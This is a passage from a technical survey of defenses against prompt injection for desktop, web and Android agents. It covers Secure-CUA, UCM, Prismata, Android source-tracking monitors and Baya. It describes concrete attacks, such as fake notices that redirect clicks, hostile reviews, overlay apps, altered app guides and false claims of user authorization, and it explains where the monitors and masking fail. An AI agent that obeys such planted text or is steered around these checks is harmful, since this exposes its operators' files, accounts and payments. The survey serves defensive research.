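I is the operator's instruction, H is the record of earlier steps, and o_T and o_U are the trusted and untrusted parts of the screen. The function f_end extracts the permitted values from the untrusted part, and f_act builds an action from them. The planner must fix both functions before the software reads o_U, and the equation must hold whatever o_U contains.

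In Bob's case, f_end returns the text of the review, v, and the action is

f_act(o_T, v) = Type("Description Field", v)

An attacker who rewrites the review changes only v. The instruction to use the Title field becomes part of the text that the agent types into the Description field.

Grounding integrity means that the agent's clicks reach the element named in the action, whatever the untrusted part of the screen shows:

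Target(Ground(a, o_T, o_U)) = Target(Ground(a, o_T)) = d

Here a is the chosen action, and Ground turns it into clicks and keystrokes. Target gives the element they reach, and d is the element the action names. For Bob, d is the Description field. If the advertisement diverts the click to the Title field, the expression on the left no longer equals d, so the condition fails even though the agent chose the right action. Secure-CUA prevents this by looking for the field on the masked screen, where the advertisement is only a solid block.

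The paper proves that if both conditions hold at every step, untrusted content can't exceed its permitted influence at any point in a run, however long. This remains true even if the attacker changes the content in response to what the agent does.

### An attack on the earlier design

The planner in Foerster and colleagues' system, which *Secure-CUA* calls CaMeL-CUA, never sees the screen. The system still doesn't satisfy grounding integrity, because the model that locates buttons sees the whole screen.

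To demonstrate the problem, the researchers gave CaMeL-CUA the task of upvoting a particular post on a forum. In a fake moderator notice, they wrote that the voting buttons had moved and gave a position for the upvote button. The program correctly queried the model for the upvote button, but the model returned the position from the notice, and the click downvoted a different post.

The attack worked in 4 of 5 runs. One success is enough to show that the flaw exists, but so few runs leave the true success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%. The program took the same branch it would have taken without the attack, so the paper treats this as a separate problem from branch steering. The distinction is subtle, since Foerster and colleagues' fake cookie notice also works by making the model return the wrong position.

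### Success rates and costs

The researchers tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working websites modelled on real ones. The tasks covered a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The researchers ran each task five times with each of three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for a total of 6,000 runs.

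| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.12% | 141 seconds | 375,000 |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 seconds | 414,000 |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 408 seconds | 182,000 |

On average, the protection lowered the success rate by 1.57 percentage points and tripled the time taken. The difference in success varied a lot between models and websites. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the unprotected agent on all four websites, including by 20.4 points on the administration pages. The researchers suggest that dividing the work leaves the planner with less to handle on crowded pages. Secure-CUA's worst result with Claude Opus 5 was 13.4 points below the unprotected agent's.

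The comparison with CaMeL-CUA is less even because CaMeL-CUA planned with GPT-5 throughout, while Secure-CUA planned with the newer models. The older planner may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, since CaMeL-CUA also had to write its whole program in advance and could not revise it.

### What the guarantee depends on

These 6,000 runs measured how useful Secure-CUA is when nobody is attacking it. The case for its security rests on the proof. Unlike a test, a proof can cover attacks that no one has thought of, but it holds only if its assumptions are true.

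The main assumption is that the software correctly identifies the untrusted parts of the screen and covers everything an attacker could have written. The handwritten rules for the tests had 18 entries for the forum, 24 for the shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the administration pages. If the rules miss a region, the planner reads whatever is there. The proof also assumes that the website's developer is honest, that the software has no exploitable flaws, and that the model locates elements accurately on the masked screen, though it can still make ordinary misclicks.

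Bounded endorsement also does not guarantee that an answer is correct. If the isolated model misreads the amount on a bill, or hostile text causes it to report the wrong amount, the program will still use that figure in the way the planner permitted.

### UCM and Prismata

Two related systems from July 2026 offer some evidence about what happens when the labels are wrong and whether software can produce the labels. Both systems were built for web pages, so they can use the structure in the pages' underlying code.

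*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents UCM, which also masks untrusted regions and lets the agent ask a quarantined model about them. The answer must be yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a short list, so it can't carry an instruction in words. Unlike in Secure-CUA, the answer goes back to the model that chooses the actions.

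The researchers tested UCM on GitLab with attacks they had strengthened, because recent models resisted the originals. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4, and 8% of the time when its instructions included a warning about them. None succeeded against UCM. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled one hostile region as trusted, the rate rose to 6%, which removed most of UCM's advantage over the warning.

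Software that does the labeling seems likely to make errors of this kind. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code of web pages with all the text removed, so that hostile text couldn't influence the model, and asked it to identify the untrusted regions. It missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, but about 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab.

UCM can also act on a wrong value. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it asks the quarantined model about each project in turn until it finds the right one. An attacker who gets that model to answer yes for a different project can have Marko invited to that one.

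Tasks that need free text are harder for UCM, which releases such text to the agent only after a person approves it. This would interrupt many tasks, judging by Secure-CUA's tests, in which 47.6% of questions about masked regions asked for free text. *Secure-CUA* also objects that UCM does not limit how the agent uses the answers. This is formally correct, but an attacker can do little with a yes or a number compared with a paragraph.

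*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) is designed to need no handwritten labels. For each button or link, a model judges whether the task requires it. The model sees only that element and the parts of the page that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't affect the judgment. Another check works inward from the outermost part of the page and labels each region before revealing what is inside. If a heading such as "Reviews" suggests that other people wrote the contents, everything inside is labeled untrusted. Software then removes the untrusted content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest of it read-only.

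The method relies on hostile text rarely enclosing a button. Villa and colleagues examined about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real websites. Only 1.2% enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and about 0.1% did so without an earlier clue that the content was untrusted.

In tests, Prismata cut the average success rate of pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. But Prismata handles only page text, not screenshots. It also lets the agent read untrusted content the task requires, so a hostile review could still steer the agent toward any button the task permits. In that respect, Prismata limits the damage a misled agent can do, whereas the other designs try to keep the agent from being misled.

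### No test on a phone yet

None of these systems has a published test on a phone. Foerster and colleagues tested theirs on desktop programs. The other three groups used websites, and *Secure-CUA* lists mobile devices as future work. *Not an A11y* (2026) examines text that reaches an agent through Android's accessibility tree, and says that most evaluations of prompt-injection defenses assume the hostile text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output. *AOHP* (2026) describes an Android system for agents that moves the tracking of untrusted data into the operating system, but it doesn't test either design.

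The single long program would probably be easier to adapt to phones, because it treats the whole screen as untrusted and needs no labels. But it would still be vulnerable to branch steering. Plans for phone tasks would presumably include steps to dismiss permission requests and pop-ups, much as web plans dismiss cookie notices. A malicious app that can draw over other apps, like the one in the July study, could put a false request where the program expects a real one.

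Secure-CUA offers better protection against that attack, but only if the software masks the false request. On a website, the software can use the page's code to decide what to mask. An Android agent has no equally good source of information, and Ahn and Lee write that such agents can't reliably tell which app or document supplied the content they read.

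## The view that the phone should report the source of what it displays

Supporters of this view want Android to give the agent its record of which app owns each window. Android has this record until it merges the windows into one picture, so it could supply part of what these agents lack.

An agent's developer cannot reliably work out from a screenshot which app drew what, because a malicious app can draw whatever will mislead the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that Android gives agents like the ones they attacked no trusted sign to distinguish a genuine system dialog from one an app has drawn on top.

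Several other proposals need the same record. Secure-CUA can't mask untrusted regions without a list of them, and Willison and Bista's rule can't lower an agent's permissions unless software can identify whose words the agent has read.

### What the accessibility tree records

Android's closest equivalent to a source record is the accessibility tree. Each node in the tree describes one piece of the interface, including its text, element type, position in the tree and the name of the app that supplied it. In the packing-list example, the app names would probably distinguish the list from the notification above it, but they would attribute the notification to Android's own interface.

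In October 2026, Ahn and Lee examined what the tree records about web pages inside apps. Many apps display these pages through a component called WebView, and a page often contains frames, such as advertisements, from other sites. Browsers distinguish sites by origin, which is usually a protocol such as HTTPS, a host name and a port number.

The researchers embedded one web page in another, gave each a different origin, and put a marked sentence in each. Scripts running inside the pages reported both origins correctly, so the browser had the information. They then read the pages with an ordinary accessibility service and with extra logging at the point where Android hands over the accessibility nodes.

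Neither method produced an origin. The nodes for both sentences listed the same app, element type and kinds of extra detail, such as position and the role "paragraph". Of the 191 records in the log, 11 contained a web address, all from the host app's address bar.

The tree marked where the embedded page began, so an agent could refuse to use anything in an embedded frame, but it couldn't accept a frame from a payment company and reject one from an advertiser. A rule that uses only the app's name, the element's type and ID, and the list of extra fields gets identical input for both sentences, so it must treat them the same way.

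Repeating the test on an unmodified copy of Android 16 with Google's own WebView gave the same result. But the researchers tested only two versions of WebView with one simple page, and their logs truncated long values, so they don't claim that every version omits origins. Android also doesn't guarantee that the field will be present. When the researchers reported a related concern to the vendor, it asked them to file the WebView finding separately. It had not confirmed either as a vulnerability.

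### A monitor that checks which apps the agent has read

Ahn and Lee also built a modified version of Android that uses the app names it does have. Their test agent reads other apps through accessibility and sends messages by calling a function in a chat app written for the experiment. The monitor works as follows:

1. When Android delivers a node to the agent, it logs the name of the app that supplied the node.
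2. When the agent asks to send a message, Android collects the names of all the apps the agent has read in the past 60 seconds, leaving out the agent itself and the chat app.
3. Android issues a signed token that ties this set of names to the agent, the function and the exact contents of the call.
4. Android and the chat app each check the request against a rule before the message goes out.

The rule for an action a is

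Admit(a) = Confirmed(a) ∨ (S ⊆ T)

The symbol ∨ means "or". S is the set of apps the agent has just read, and T is a fixed set of trusted apps that the agent cannot change. The monitor therefore allows an action if the user has confirmed it through a trusted screen, or if the agent has recently read only trusted apps. If the log is empty, the monitor assumes an untrusted source. It does not check functions that only read data.

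The researchers tested the monitor with two small open models that readily follow instructions in hostile text. An untrusted app displayed content meant to redirect a message to the attacker, and the user had not confirmed anything.

| Model | Hostile messages the model tried to send | Hostile messages sent | Legitimate messages attempted | Legitimate messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
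| Phi-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The monitor blocked every attack, but also every legitimate message, because the agent had read the untrusted app within the past minute. In a few smaller checks, it allowed all three tasks that used only a trusted app and blocked all three harmless tasks that used content from another app. It also blocked a harmless task that began soon after one that had read outside content, because the log doesn't reset between tasks.

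The results were better in a second configuration, where the test software supplied the list of sources and marked the legitimate calls as already confirmed. The monitor blocked all 10 attacks and admitted all 10 legitimate messages. But Ahn and Lee acknowledge that an ordinary confirmation prompt would have done as well given the same approvals.

In that configuration, hostile text also claimed that the user had authorized it. Qwen2.5-7B treated the claim as true in all 10 trials, but the monitor still let nothing through because it checks the list of apps and doesn't process the text.

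In effect, the monitor is a coarse version of Willison and Bista's rule, with apps in place of people. It is quick, since creating or checking a token takes well under a millisecond. Its main drawback is that it blocks some legitimate work.

Much of that drawback arises because the monitor only tracks which apps the agent reads. Its log can show that the agent read a shopping app 30 seconds ago, but not whether the recipient's name came from that app. A finer system would follow each piece of data, as *AOHP* does for sensitive data across app screens, files and approval requests.

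### A record for each selected passage

Ahn and Lee's second prototype adds the origins missing from WebView's accessibility data. They modified Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, to attach an origin to each piece of text on a page. When the user selects a passage to share, Android stores a copy with its origin and gives the agent only a reference to it. If the agent then asks to send the passage, software on the phone looks up the stored copy and its origin instead of relying on the agent's account of them.

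To test this, the researchers put identical text in two frames, one from an approved origin and one from an unapproved origin, and compared three rules.

| Rule | Text from the approved origin | Text from the unapproved origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the app that displays the page | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refuse all embedded web content | Refused | Refused |
| Check the origin | Allowed | Refused |

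Only the last rule gave the right answer for both. The stored copy also protects against changes after approval. When the researchers altered the page after the selection, the chat app still sent the text the user had approved.

The prototype is far from a finished defense. The test software simulated the user's selection and approval, and an app that impersonated the browser could supply false origins. The design covers only exact copies of text, so a summary or translation would need separate approval. In 24 trials with a live agent, the model never chose the unapproved passage, so the researchers had to submit the hostile requests themselves. The prompt in those trials labeled both passages, which a real agent's accessibility data would not do.

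### Signed elements and trusted dialogs

Zhang and colleagues suggest platform changes for the most sensitive parts of the screen. Android could sign interface elements cryptographically, or it could run critical dialogs in a trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the rest of the phone's software. They did not build either one.

A password field, for example, could carry a signature naming the app that owns it, which the agent's software would check before typing. In the July attack, the copy of WeChat's login page would have carried the malicious app's name or no signature, and the agent could have refused to enter the password. The phone would have to send the signature to the agent as data alongside the screenshot, because any app can draw a convincing imitation of a signature on the screen.

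Android Protected Confirmation already offers such a protected dialog, but only for short statements that a person approves. Neither idea would help with a scam message inside the real WeChat, because all the elements on the screen would carry valid signatures.

### Functions that replace the screen

An agent has less need to know the source of what a screen displays if it calls an app's functions instead of reading the screen. AppFunctions let an Android app offer named functions, such as "create a task", to an assistant. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares them to MCP tools that run on the phone. The app's developer writes each function and describes what it does and what values it needs. Android indexes the functions, and the assistant picks one and fills in the values.

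A function call avoids some of the problems with taps. It can't land on the wrong button, and another app can't draw over it. A call to send a message also includes the recipient and the text, so an outside checker can examine both. Google's *Add the AppFunctions API to your app* tells developers to offer only narrow access and safe, non-destructive actions.

However, functions still return text that other people wrote. In one of Google's examples, a user asks the assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, reads the results, and passes the ingredients to the shopping app as a list of text strings. If the email contains a hostile instruction, the model reads it just as it would on a screen.

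The functions' types don't solve this, because the type "text" doesn't record who wrote the text. Ahn and Lee note that Android authenticates the app that makes a call but not the source of the call's contents. A message the user dictated and one the agent copied from an advertisement reach the chat app under the same identity. The same problem arose when Hardy's compiler requested to open a file.

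AppFunctions are available on Android 16 and later, but most apps can't yet offer theirs to Gemini's users. In February, Google (2026) described the work as in its "early, beta stages". The program that lets developers connect their functions to Gemini opened as a preview in late October, according to *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too* (Diaz, 2026). Until a connected app has gone through Google's publishing process, only testers its developer has listed can use it with Gemini.

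### Limits on the sites an agent may use

Chrome has access to the origins that WebView's accessibility data omits, and Google uses them to restrict Chrome's own agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the method Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and divides them into a read-only set and a read-writable set. The agent may read from origins in both sets, but may click and type only on those in the read-writable set. Chrome withholds frames from all other origins, so an unrelated advertisement never reaches the model.

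The gating function doesn't receive the pages' content, so nothing written on a hostile page can get that page added to either set. Before the agent visits a new site, a separate model checks whether the site suits the task. To prevent leaks, Chrome also allows model-written web addresses only if they are known and public.

This design limits the damage from a hijacked agent, but it can't distinguish between people who write on the same site. A shop's own text and its user reviews have the same origin, and Parker names user reviews as one place where attacks appear.

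The first version was also simpler than the design, and in December 2025 it tracked only the read-writable set. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports an attack that stole data from one site through another in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The paper also reports that Chrome with Gemini met the conditions for the same attack, provided a prompt injection succeeded.

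### Agents built into the phone

Many apps offer no functions, so Google also lets some assistants operate the screen. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework for assistants preinstalled by the phone's maker. The assistant needs a special permission and requests a session with up to six apps. Android asks the user for consent the first time, then runs the apps on a separate virtual display. The assistant takes screenshots there, sends taps and text, and can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a payment.

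Gemini's task automation uses this framework and is publicly available. It started in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that by 12 November, Google's servers were sending phones running stable Android 17 a list of 114 permitted apps. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a fake version doesn't qualify. When Siddiqui had Gemini order food, it filled the cart and left the payment to him. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that Google also extended the feature that week, as a beta, to recent Pixel and Galaxy phones in Britain, India and Japan.

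This arrangement guarantees which app is on the virtual display, because Android placed it there. A laptop agent has no such guarantee about the main screen. The separate display may also keep out other apps' notifications and floating layers, which would block several of the July attacks, though only a test could confirm this. But the assistant still works from screenshots, so it has no record of who wrote what within the permitted app.

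### What a laptop agent can use

Google designed most of these interfaces for software on the phone. An agent attached from a laptop can reach some of them through ADB.

| Interface | Whom it is for | Available to a laptop agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Screen readers and other services the phone's owner turns on | Yes, through ADB |
| AppFunctions | Assistants with Android's authorization | Yes, through testing commands |
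| Computer Control | Assistants the phone's maker preinstalled | No documented route |
| Agent Origin Sets | Chrome's own agent | No |

The AppFunctions route is a side effect of testing. Android normally lets an app call other apps' functions only if it is an authorized system assistant. But the ADB shell already has the necessary permission, as Mak notes in *Add a shell command to execute an app function*, a change to Android's source code, so any program that can use ADB on an approved laptop can call the functions. Android identifies the caller only as the shell, not as the program that made the request.

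Google's *adb interaction testing* gives instructions for these commands and includes two relevant warnings. The first is about the functions' descriptions. Apps supply these, so a malicious app could use one to pass text to a coding assistant without displaying anything on the screen. If a description contains a request for something else, such as running a shell command on the computer, Google says the assistant should quote the request to the user instead of acting on it. An unrestricted list includes the functions of every installed app, so Google tells users to list only those of the app they are developing.

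The other warning is to wrap the values for a function in single quotation marks when passing them to the shell. A stranger's text can also contain single quotation marks, so a framework that only did this could repeat AppAgent's mistake.

The larger difficulty for a laptop is enforcement. When an agent runs on the phone and acts through AppFunctions, Android can record what the agent reads and block what it does, which is how Ahn and Lee's monitor works. But a tap sent through ADB isn't a function call, so the monitor wouldn't check it, and Android has no control over a command on the laptop. To protect the laptop, the phone would have to send its record with each screenshot, and software on the laptop would have to enforce a rule based on that record.

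### A genuine app with a stranger's message

The most serious objection is that an app's name doesn't establish whether the content it displays can be trusted. Google's list for Gemini includes Slack, Outlook and Teams, although Siddiqui found that being listed doesn't guarantee that automation works yet. The certificate check can prove that the app is the real Slack, but anyone in the conversation may have written the message on the screen. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) observes that mobile agents often encounter information from many untrusted third parties. Ahn and Lee's monitor likewise doesn't flag hostile content inside a trusted app.

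A full record would name the app, the website and the author of the displayed text. Android can identify the app and the browser can identify the website, but usually only the messaging app or website that received the text can identify its author. Android could define a standard field for apps to report the sender of each message, but the record would be accurate only if the apps filled it in correctly.

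App names would still help against an attacker whose app displays content where it shouldn't. The fake login page and the nearly transparent text both came from such an app, and a reliable list of windows would have exposed it. The list would do little against someone who sends an ordinary message to an app the operator uses every day. In that case, the phone's report would mainly identify regions that other defenses should treat as untrusted.

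### Google's control over access

If only the platform can supply source information and safe ways to act, its owner also decides which agents get them. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* states that developers are "fully in control" of AppFunctions, but Google and phone makers control which assistants may call them. Google also decides which developers' apps Gemini can use. In India, Gemini can order through Zomato but not through its rival Swiggy, which isn't on Google's list. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says the company is developing new protections against prompt injection for Gemini's actions on Android, which rival agents may not receive.

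On 16 July 2026, European regulators ordered Google to open AppFunctions, Computer Control and other features to competing assistants by 1 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google may require certification for the most sensitive features, including AppFunctions and Computer Control, and must publish its final terms by 1 May 2027. Google objected that such deep access for outside apps risks a security catastrophe, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026).

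The concern has some basis, since an assistant that can operate every app makes a powerful confused deputy. But Google competes with the companies it would certify. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that the certification scheme lets Google keep much of its control, because conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are too vague for regulators to test.

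The objection about power applies less to source information than to the right to act. Android could tell any agent with permission to capture the screen which apps appear on it, without letting the agent call any functions. However, the Commission's decision concerns assistants that people install on their phones, so an agent on a laptop would probably still depend on ADB and the information it provides.

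## Where the views disagree, worked through on one task

Even if Android reported which app was on the screen, a laptop agent would often have to use text that a stranger had written in that app. Suppose an operator asks an agent to save the tracking number from a courier's message on the phone to a file called parcel.txt on the laptop. The agent operates the phone through ADB, and on the laptop it can write files and run commands. It opens the courier's conversation in the messaging app, reads the number and writes it to the file. If no part of the agent read the message, the message could do no harm, but the task would fail because the number appears nowhere else.

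### Four failures and six remedies

The task can go wrong in at least four ways:

1. The laptop runs part of the message as a command. This could happen if the agent's software inserts the supposed number into a line for the laptop's shell.
2. The message persuades the model to misuse a tool that the operator has given it on the laptop, for example to send away a folder of documents.
3. A tap lands on the wrong target, such as a payment button instead of the courier's conversation.
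4. The agent saves a false number. Someone may have impersonated the courier, or the message may contain wording that leads the model to pick the wrong number.

The table gives the likely effect of each remedy, deduced from the designs rather than tested in an experiment. The entries assume that the agent with limited permissions holds one open file, parcel.txt, and can't start a shell, and that the phone reports which app owns each window but not who wrote each message. Willison and Bista's rule, taken literally, would stop the agent from saving anything a courier wrote.

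| Remedy | Message runs as a command | Model misuses a laptop tool | Tap hits the wrong target | Agent saves a false number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the agent's code | Stops it | Does nothing | Makes it rarer | Does nothing |
| Train the model better | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer |
| Check each action outside the agent | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer |
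| Limit the agent's permissions | Stops it | Stops it | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Hide the message from the planner | Stops it if the answer can contain only letters and digits | Stops it | Stops deliberate lures that the software masks | Does nothing |
| Have the phone report its sources | Does nothing | Does nothing | Makes it rarer | Does nothing |

Repairing the code makes wrong taps rarer because the repaired code streams screenshots to the laptop, where other apps can't alter them. A list of windows also helps because it can show that another app has covered the conversation. If messaging apps also reported verified senders, every entry in the table's bottom row would improve, because the agent could ignore messages from everyone except the courier.

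No remedy reliably prevents the false number. An outside checker could look it up on the courier's website, but a real number for someone else's parcel might pass. Hiding the message from the planner doesn't help, because the isolated model still has to report what the message contains. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses machine-checked proofs to analyze agent designs, gives a related example in which the isolated model copies private notes into a reply and the agent then sends the reply as planned.

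People also disagree about whether a false number is a security failure. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) excludes lies that would also fool a person. By that standard, a convincing forgery of a courier's message is false information, while wording that makes the model choose the wrong number is an attack on the agent. The operator gets a useless file in both cases, but only the second is evidence against the agent's design.

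### Separating a stranger's text from the phone's own controls

Supporters of masking think software can separate the trustworthy parts of a screen from the untrustworthy ones. On a phone, software may not have enough information to do this.

In the courier task, whether to trust any of the screen matters more for the agent's taps on the phone than for its work on the laptop. The agent can treat the whole screen as untrusted and still copy one number into one file. But to open the right conversation, it has to distinguish the app's own controls from names and previews that other people supplied. Even the sender's name is weak evidence of who sent a message, because people who send bulk texts can often choose the name that appears.

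Secure-CUA relies on handwritten rules about a web page's code, and Android's source fields are a poor substitute. In the accessibility data Ahn and Lee collected, the sentences from their two websites had different positions and sizes, with widths of 1,063 and 379. Software could use those values to tell the sentences apart, but not to identify which website each came from.

A phone agent also reads text that masking the screen image would not hide. *Not an A11y* tests hostile text that is in Android's accessibility data but not on the screen, so software would have to mask that data as well as the pixels. It also tests changes to AppCards, stored guides to particular apps that one kind of agent consults while planning. These guides never appear on the screen or in the accessibility data, so an altered guide can add a goal the operator never set even if the software masks every stranger's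 message perfectly.

A test of labeling on real phone screens could settle the question. Researchers would fill popular apps with messages, reviews and advertisements whose authors they knew, then give labeling software only the information that Android supplies to an agent. They would mainly measure what share of the regions written by strangers the software wrongly marked as trusted. They would also need to count the genuine controls it hid, since software that masked everything would never miss a hostile region. The test should include an app that draws over other apps, because attackers can use one.

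### How often a stranger's text decides the next step

An agent can plan the courier task without seeing the message, because the message only supplies a number and the steps are the same whatever that number is. It can't plan a request to "do whatever the courier's message asks" this way, because the message contains the steps. If most requests are like the courier task, hiding content from the planner does little to limit what the agent can do.

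Piet and colleagues looked for an answer in WebArena, the benchmark of working websites that the Secure-CUA tests also used. For each of 860 tasks, they asked whether a programmer could write the whole program from the user's request and a description of the website's functions.

| What the task needs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A fixed program, with no model reading the website's content | 699 (81%) |
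| A fixed program, plus an isolated model that reads text and returns a value | 161 (19%) |
| New steps that depend on instructions found during the task | 0 |

The courier task could belong in either of the first two rows. If the courier always writes the number in the same format, ordinary pattern matching can find it. If the message is chatty and also contains an order number and a phone number, picking out the right one might take a model.

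The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Six annotators assigned the categories by hand, without running an agent. One person first labeled all the tasks for each website, and then the group discussed the labels until it agreed, so there is no measure of how often independent judges would differ. The annotators also assumed that every website offered a complete and trustworthy set of functions, but the built-in functions of WebArena's forum cover only 33% of its tasks. Benchmark tasks are also clearer than many real requests and suit automatic scoring. A request to deal with everything in an inbox would be hard to score, and it is the kind of request that needs new steps.

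A working system called Baya has since supported much of the claim. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Baya writes and tests a Python program before it contacts the website. The researchers supplied the missing functions by hand, using browser automation where a website had none. Across three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. An agent that chose each action after reading the latest result completed 66.7% with the same functions and a browser, and 55.1% with a browser alone.

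Baya used a model to read website content even less often than the annotators expected. They had put 113 of the 709 tasks (16%) for the four websites Baya used in the second row of the table, but only 11 of 627 Baya runs (1.8%) passed website content to a model. Approximate text matching in ordinary code was often enough. Some of the programs failed, and a few of those might have succeeded with a model's help, so the true need is probably higher than 1.8%.

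Programs written in advance can also fail for trivial reasons. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description lacks the word "tracker". An agent that saw the empty result would try a shorter search. Baya can revise a failed program up to three times, but it treats a valid empty result as an answer. On the phone, a program that searched for "courier" could miss a conversation listed only under the company's name.

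In *Secure-CUA*'s 6,000 runs, 19.6% of the short programs that chose an action queried a masked region, which indicates how often the agent needed untrusted text for any purpose. Some of the answers affected which action came next, while others only supplied text to type. Ahn and Lee's analysis of AgentDojo covers only values. Of 33 tasks whose correct solution included a sensitive detail in an action such as sending or paying, 13 needed at least one detail that was missing from the user's request. At least in these benchmarks, untrusted text therefore seems to supply values quite often and new steps much less often.

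Nobody appears to have published a similar count for phone tasks. The nearest evidence is on how repetitive phone work is. Ying and colleagues report that their agent's memory of an unfamiliar app cut a long route from 18.5 steps to six or seven when the agent repeated the route. *PhoneCLI* (2026) turns parts of app interfaces into commands an agent can call. Adding these commands to AndroidWorld's standard agent reduced the average from 8.4 steps to 7.7 on the 70 tasks it solved both with and without them. Much of a route through an app may therefore be predictable, but PhoneCLI's commands replaced only a small part of the step-by-step work. Stored routes also need protection, as the attack on AppCards shows.

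Most phone research doesn't test advance planning. The standard instructions in *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a set of security tests for Android agents, tell the model to analyze the current screen and return one action. The coding agents in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* can also read each result before choosing the next command. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* warns that existing phone benchmarks mostly contain requests a person could carry out on the screen, which leaves out many things users want.

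An agent that plans before it acts may still read the page before it plans. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), the model receives the current page's accessibility tree and then writes a general plan, so hostile text on that page could influence the whole plan.

A count of how many real phone requests fall into each of the three categories above is still missing. To produce one, two people would label each request independently, and an agent would then attempt the request using a program written before any model had read the screen. AndroidWorld's 116 tasks would be a convenient start, but a sample of what people ask phone agents to do would be more informative.

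### Reading the phone and running commands in separate processes

In the July study, Zhang and colleagues attacked agents in which software on the laptop both handled the phone's screenshots and issued the commands. The courier task doesn't need that arrangement. A developer could divide it as follows:

1. One process operates the phone and asks a model to find the tracking number. It has no access to the operator's files.
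2. A small program accepts the answer only if it is short and contains nothing but letters and digits.
3. Another process, which can write to parcel.txt and do nothing else, saves the answer.

The process that reads the phone may not need to run on the laptop. Ying and colleagues' agent runs on the phone without ADB, so a similar agent could find the number there and send only the number to the laptop.

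Baya shows that a useful agent can work across such a boundary. The process that writes its program has no network access or passwords, and the process that runs the program receives only what it needs to use the website. The operating system enforces part of this separation, so that part doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

The case for a single process is stronger when a coding assistant tests an app and has to look at a broken screen, work out what is wrong and change the code. A description of the fault might take several sentences, and a filter that allows only letters and digits would make it unreadable. But if the phone-reading process can send free text to a model with a shell, that text can include a stranger's instructions. Separate processes would still keep hostile text from reaching the shell directly, but the text could mislead the second model.

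Designers must therefore decide what may cross the boundary in each direction. When a Baya program fails, the planner receives only error messages generated by trusted code, such as a notice that a required field is missing. If an error message quoted a customer's review, the review's author could send text to the planner. Information can also leak outward. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees a blocked request may learn private information from its contents, but learns none from the blocked tool's name alone.

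Developers could test whether an assistant needs phone and shell access in the same process by building two versions, one that combines them and one that separates them and limits what can pass between them. Running both on the same jobs would show how much work the separation prevents. The most useful figure would be the share of jobs in which free text from the phone had to reach the process with the shell. That share should be zero for saving tracking numbers, but it could be large for debugging apps.

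### Living with a small success rate

In several tests of recent models, attackers succeeded less than 4% of the time. Whether that is low enough depends on how often they try and how much harm one success could do.

Suppose an agent reads 20 hostile messages a year and 1% of them succeed. On average, the operator will suffer one successful attack every five years. If the worst an attack can do is put a wrong number in parcel.txt, the operator can open the message and check. If an attack can run a command with access to every file and account on the laptop, many people would refuse the same odds.

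The low rates may also not hold on phones. The adaptive attacks in *MobileProbe* succeeded more than 85% of the time on all three mobile agents it tested. On tasks that use a single app, like the phone half of the courier task, they succeeded between 75.9% and 82.4% of the time. But those agents may be much weaker than the best current models, so the figures don't refute the low rates.

Simple warnings in the prompt don't solve the problem. In *DIBench* (2026), a test of deceptive content on phones, such a warning cut the success rate of one attack on AppAgent from 43.7% to 20.0% when the agent used Qwen3-VL. With the older Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate of a different attack fell only from 45.8% to 44.0%. One attack on another agent, MobileAgent-V2, succeeded slightly more often with the warning (46.7%) than without it (44.6%).

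Structural limits can rule out some attacks rather than just making them rarer, but the measured benefit isn't always large. Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 84 attack cases with each of three models, and no attack influenced its actions. Hostile text influenced the browser-only agent 25.5% of the time on average, but no attack on that agent achieved its final goal. Against the agent with both a browser and website functions, attacks achieved their final goal in only one of six combinations of model and website, at a rate of 5.6%.

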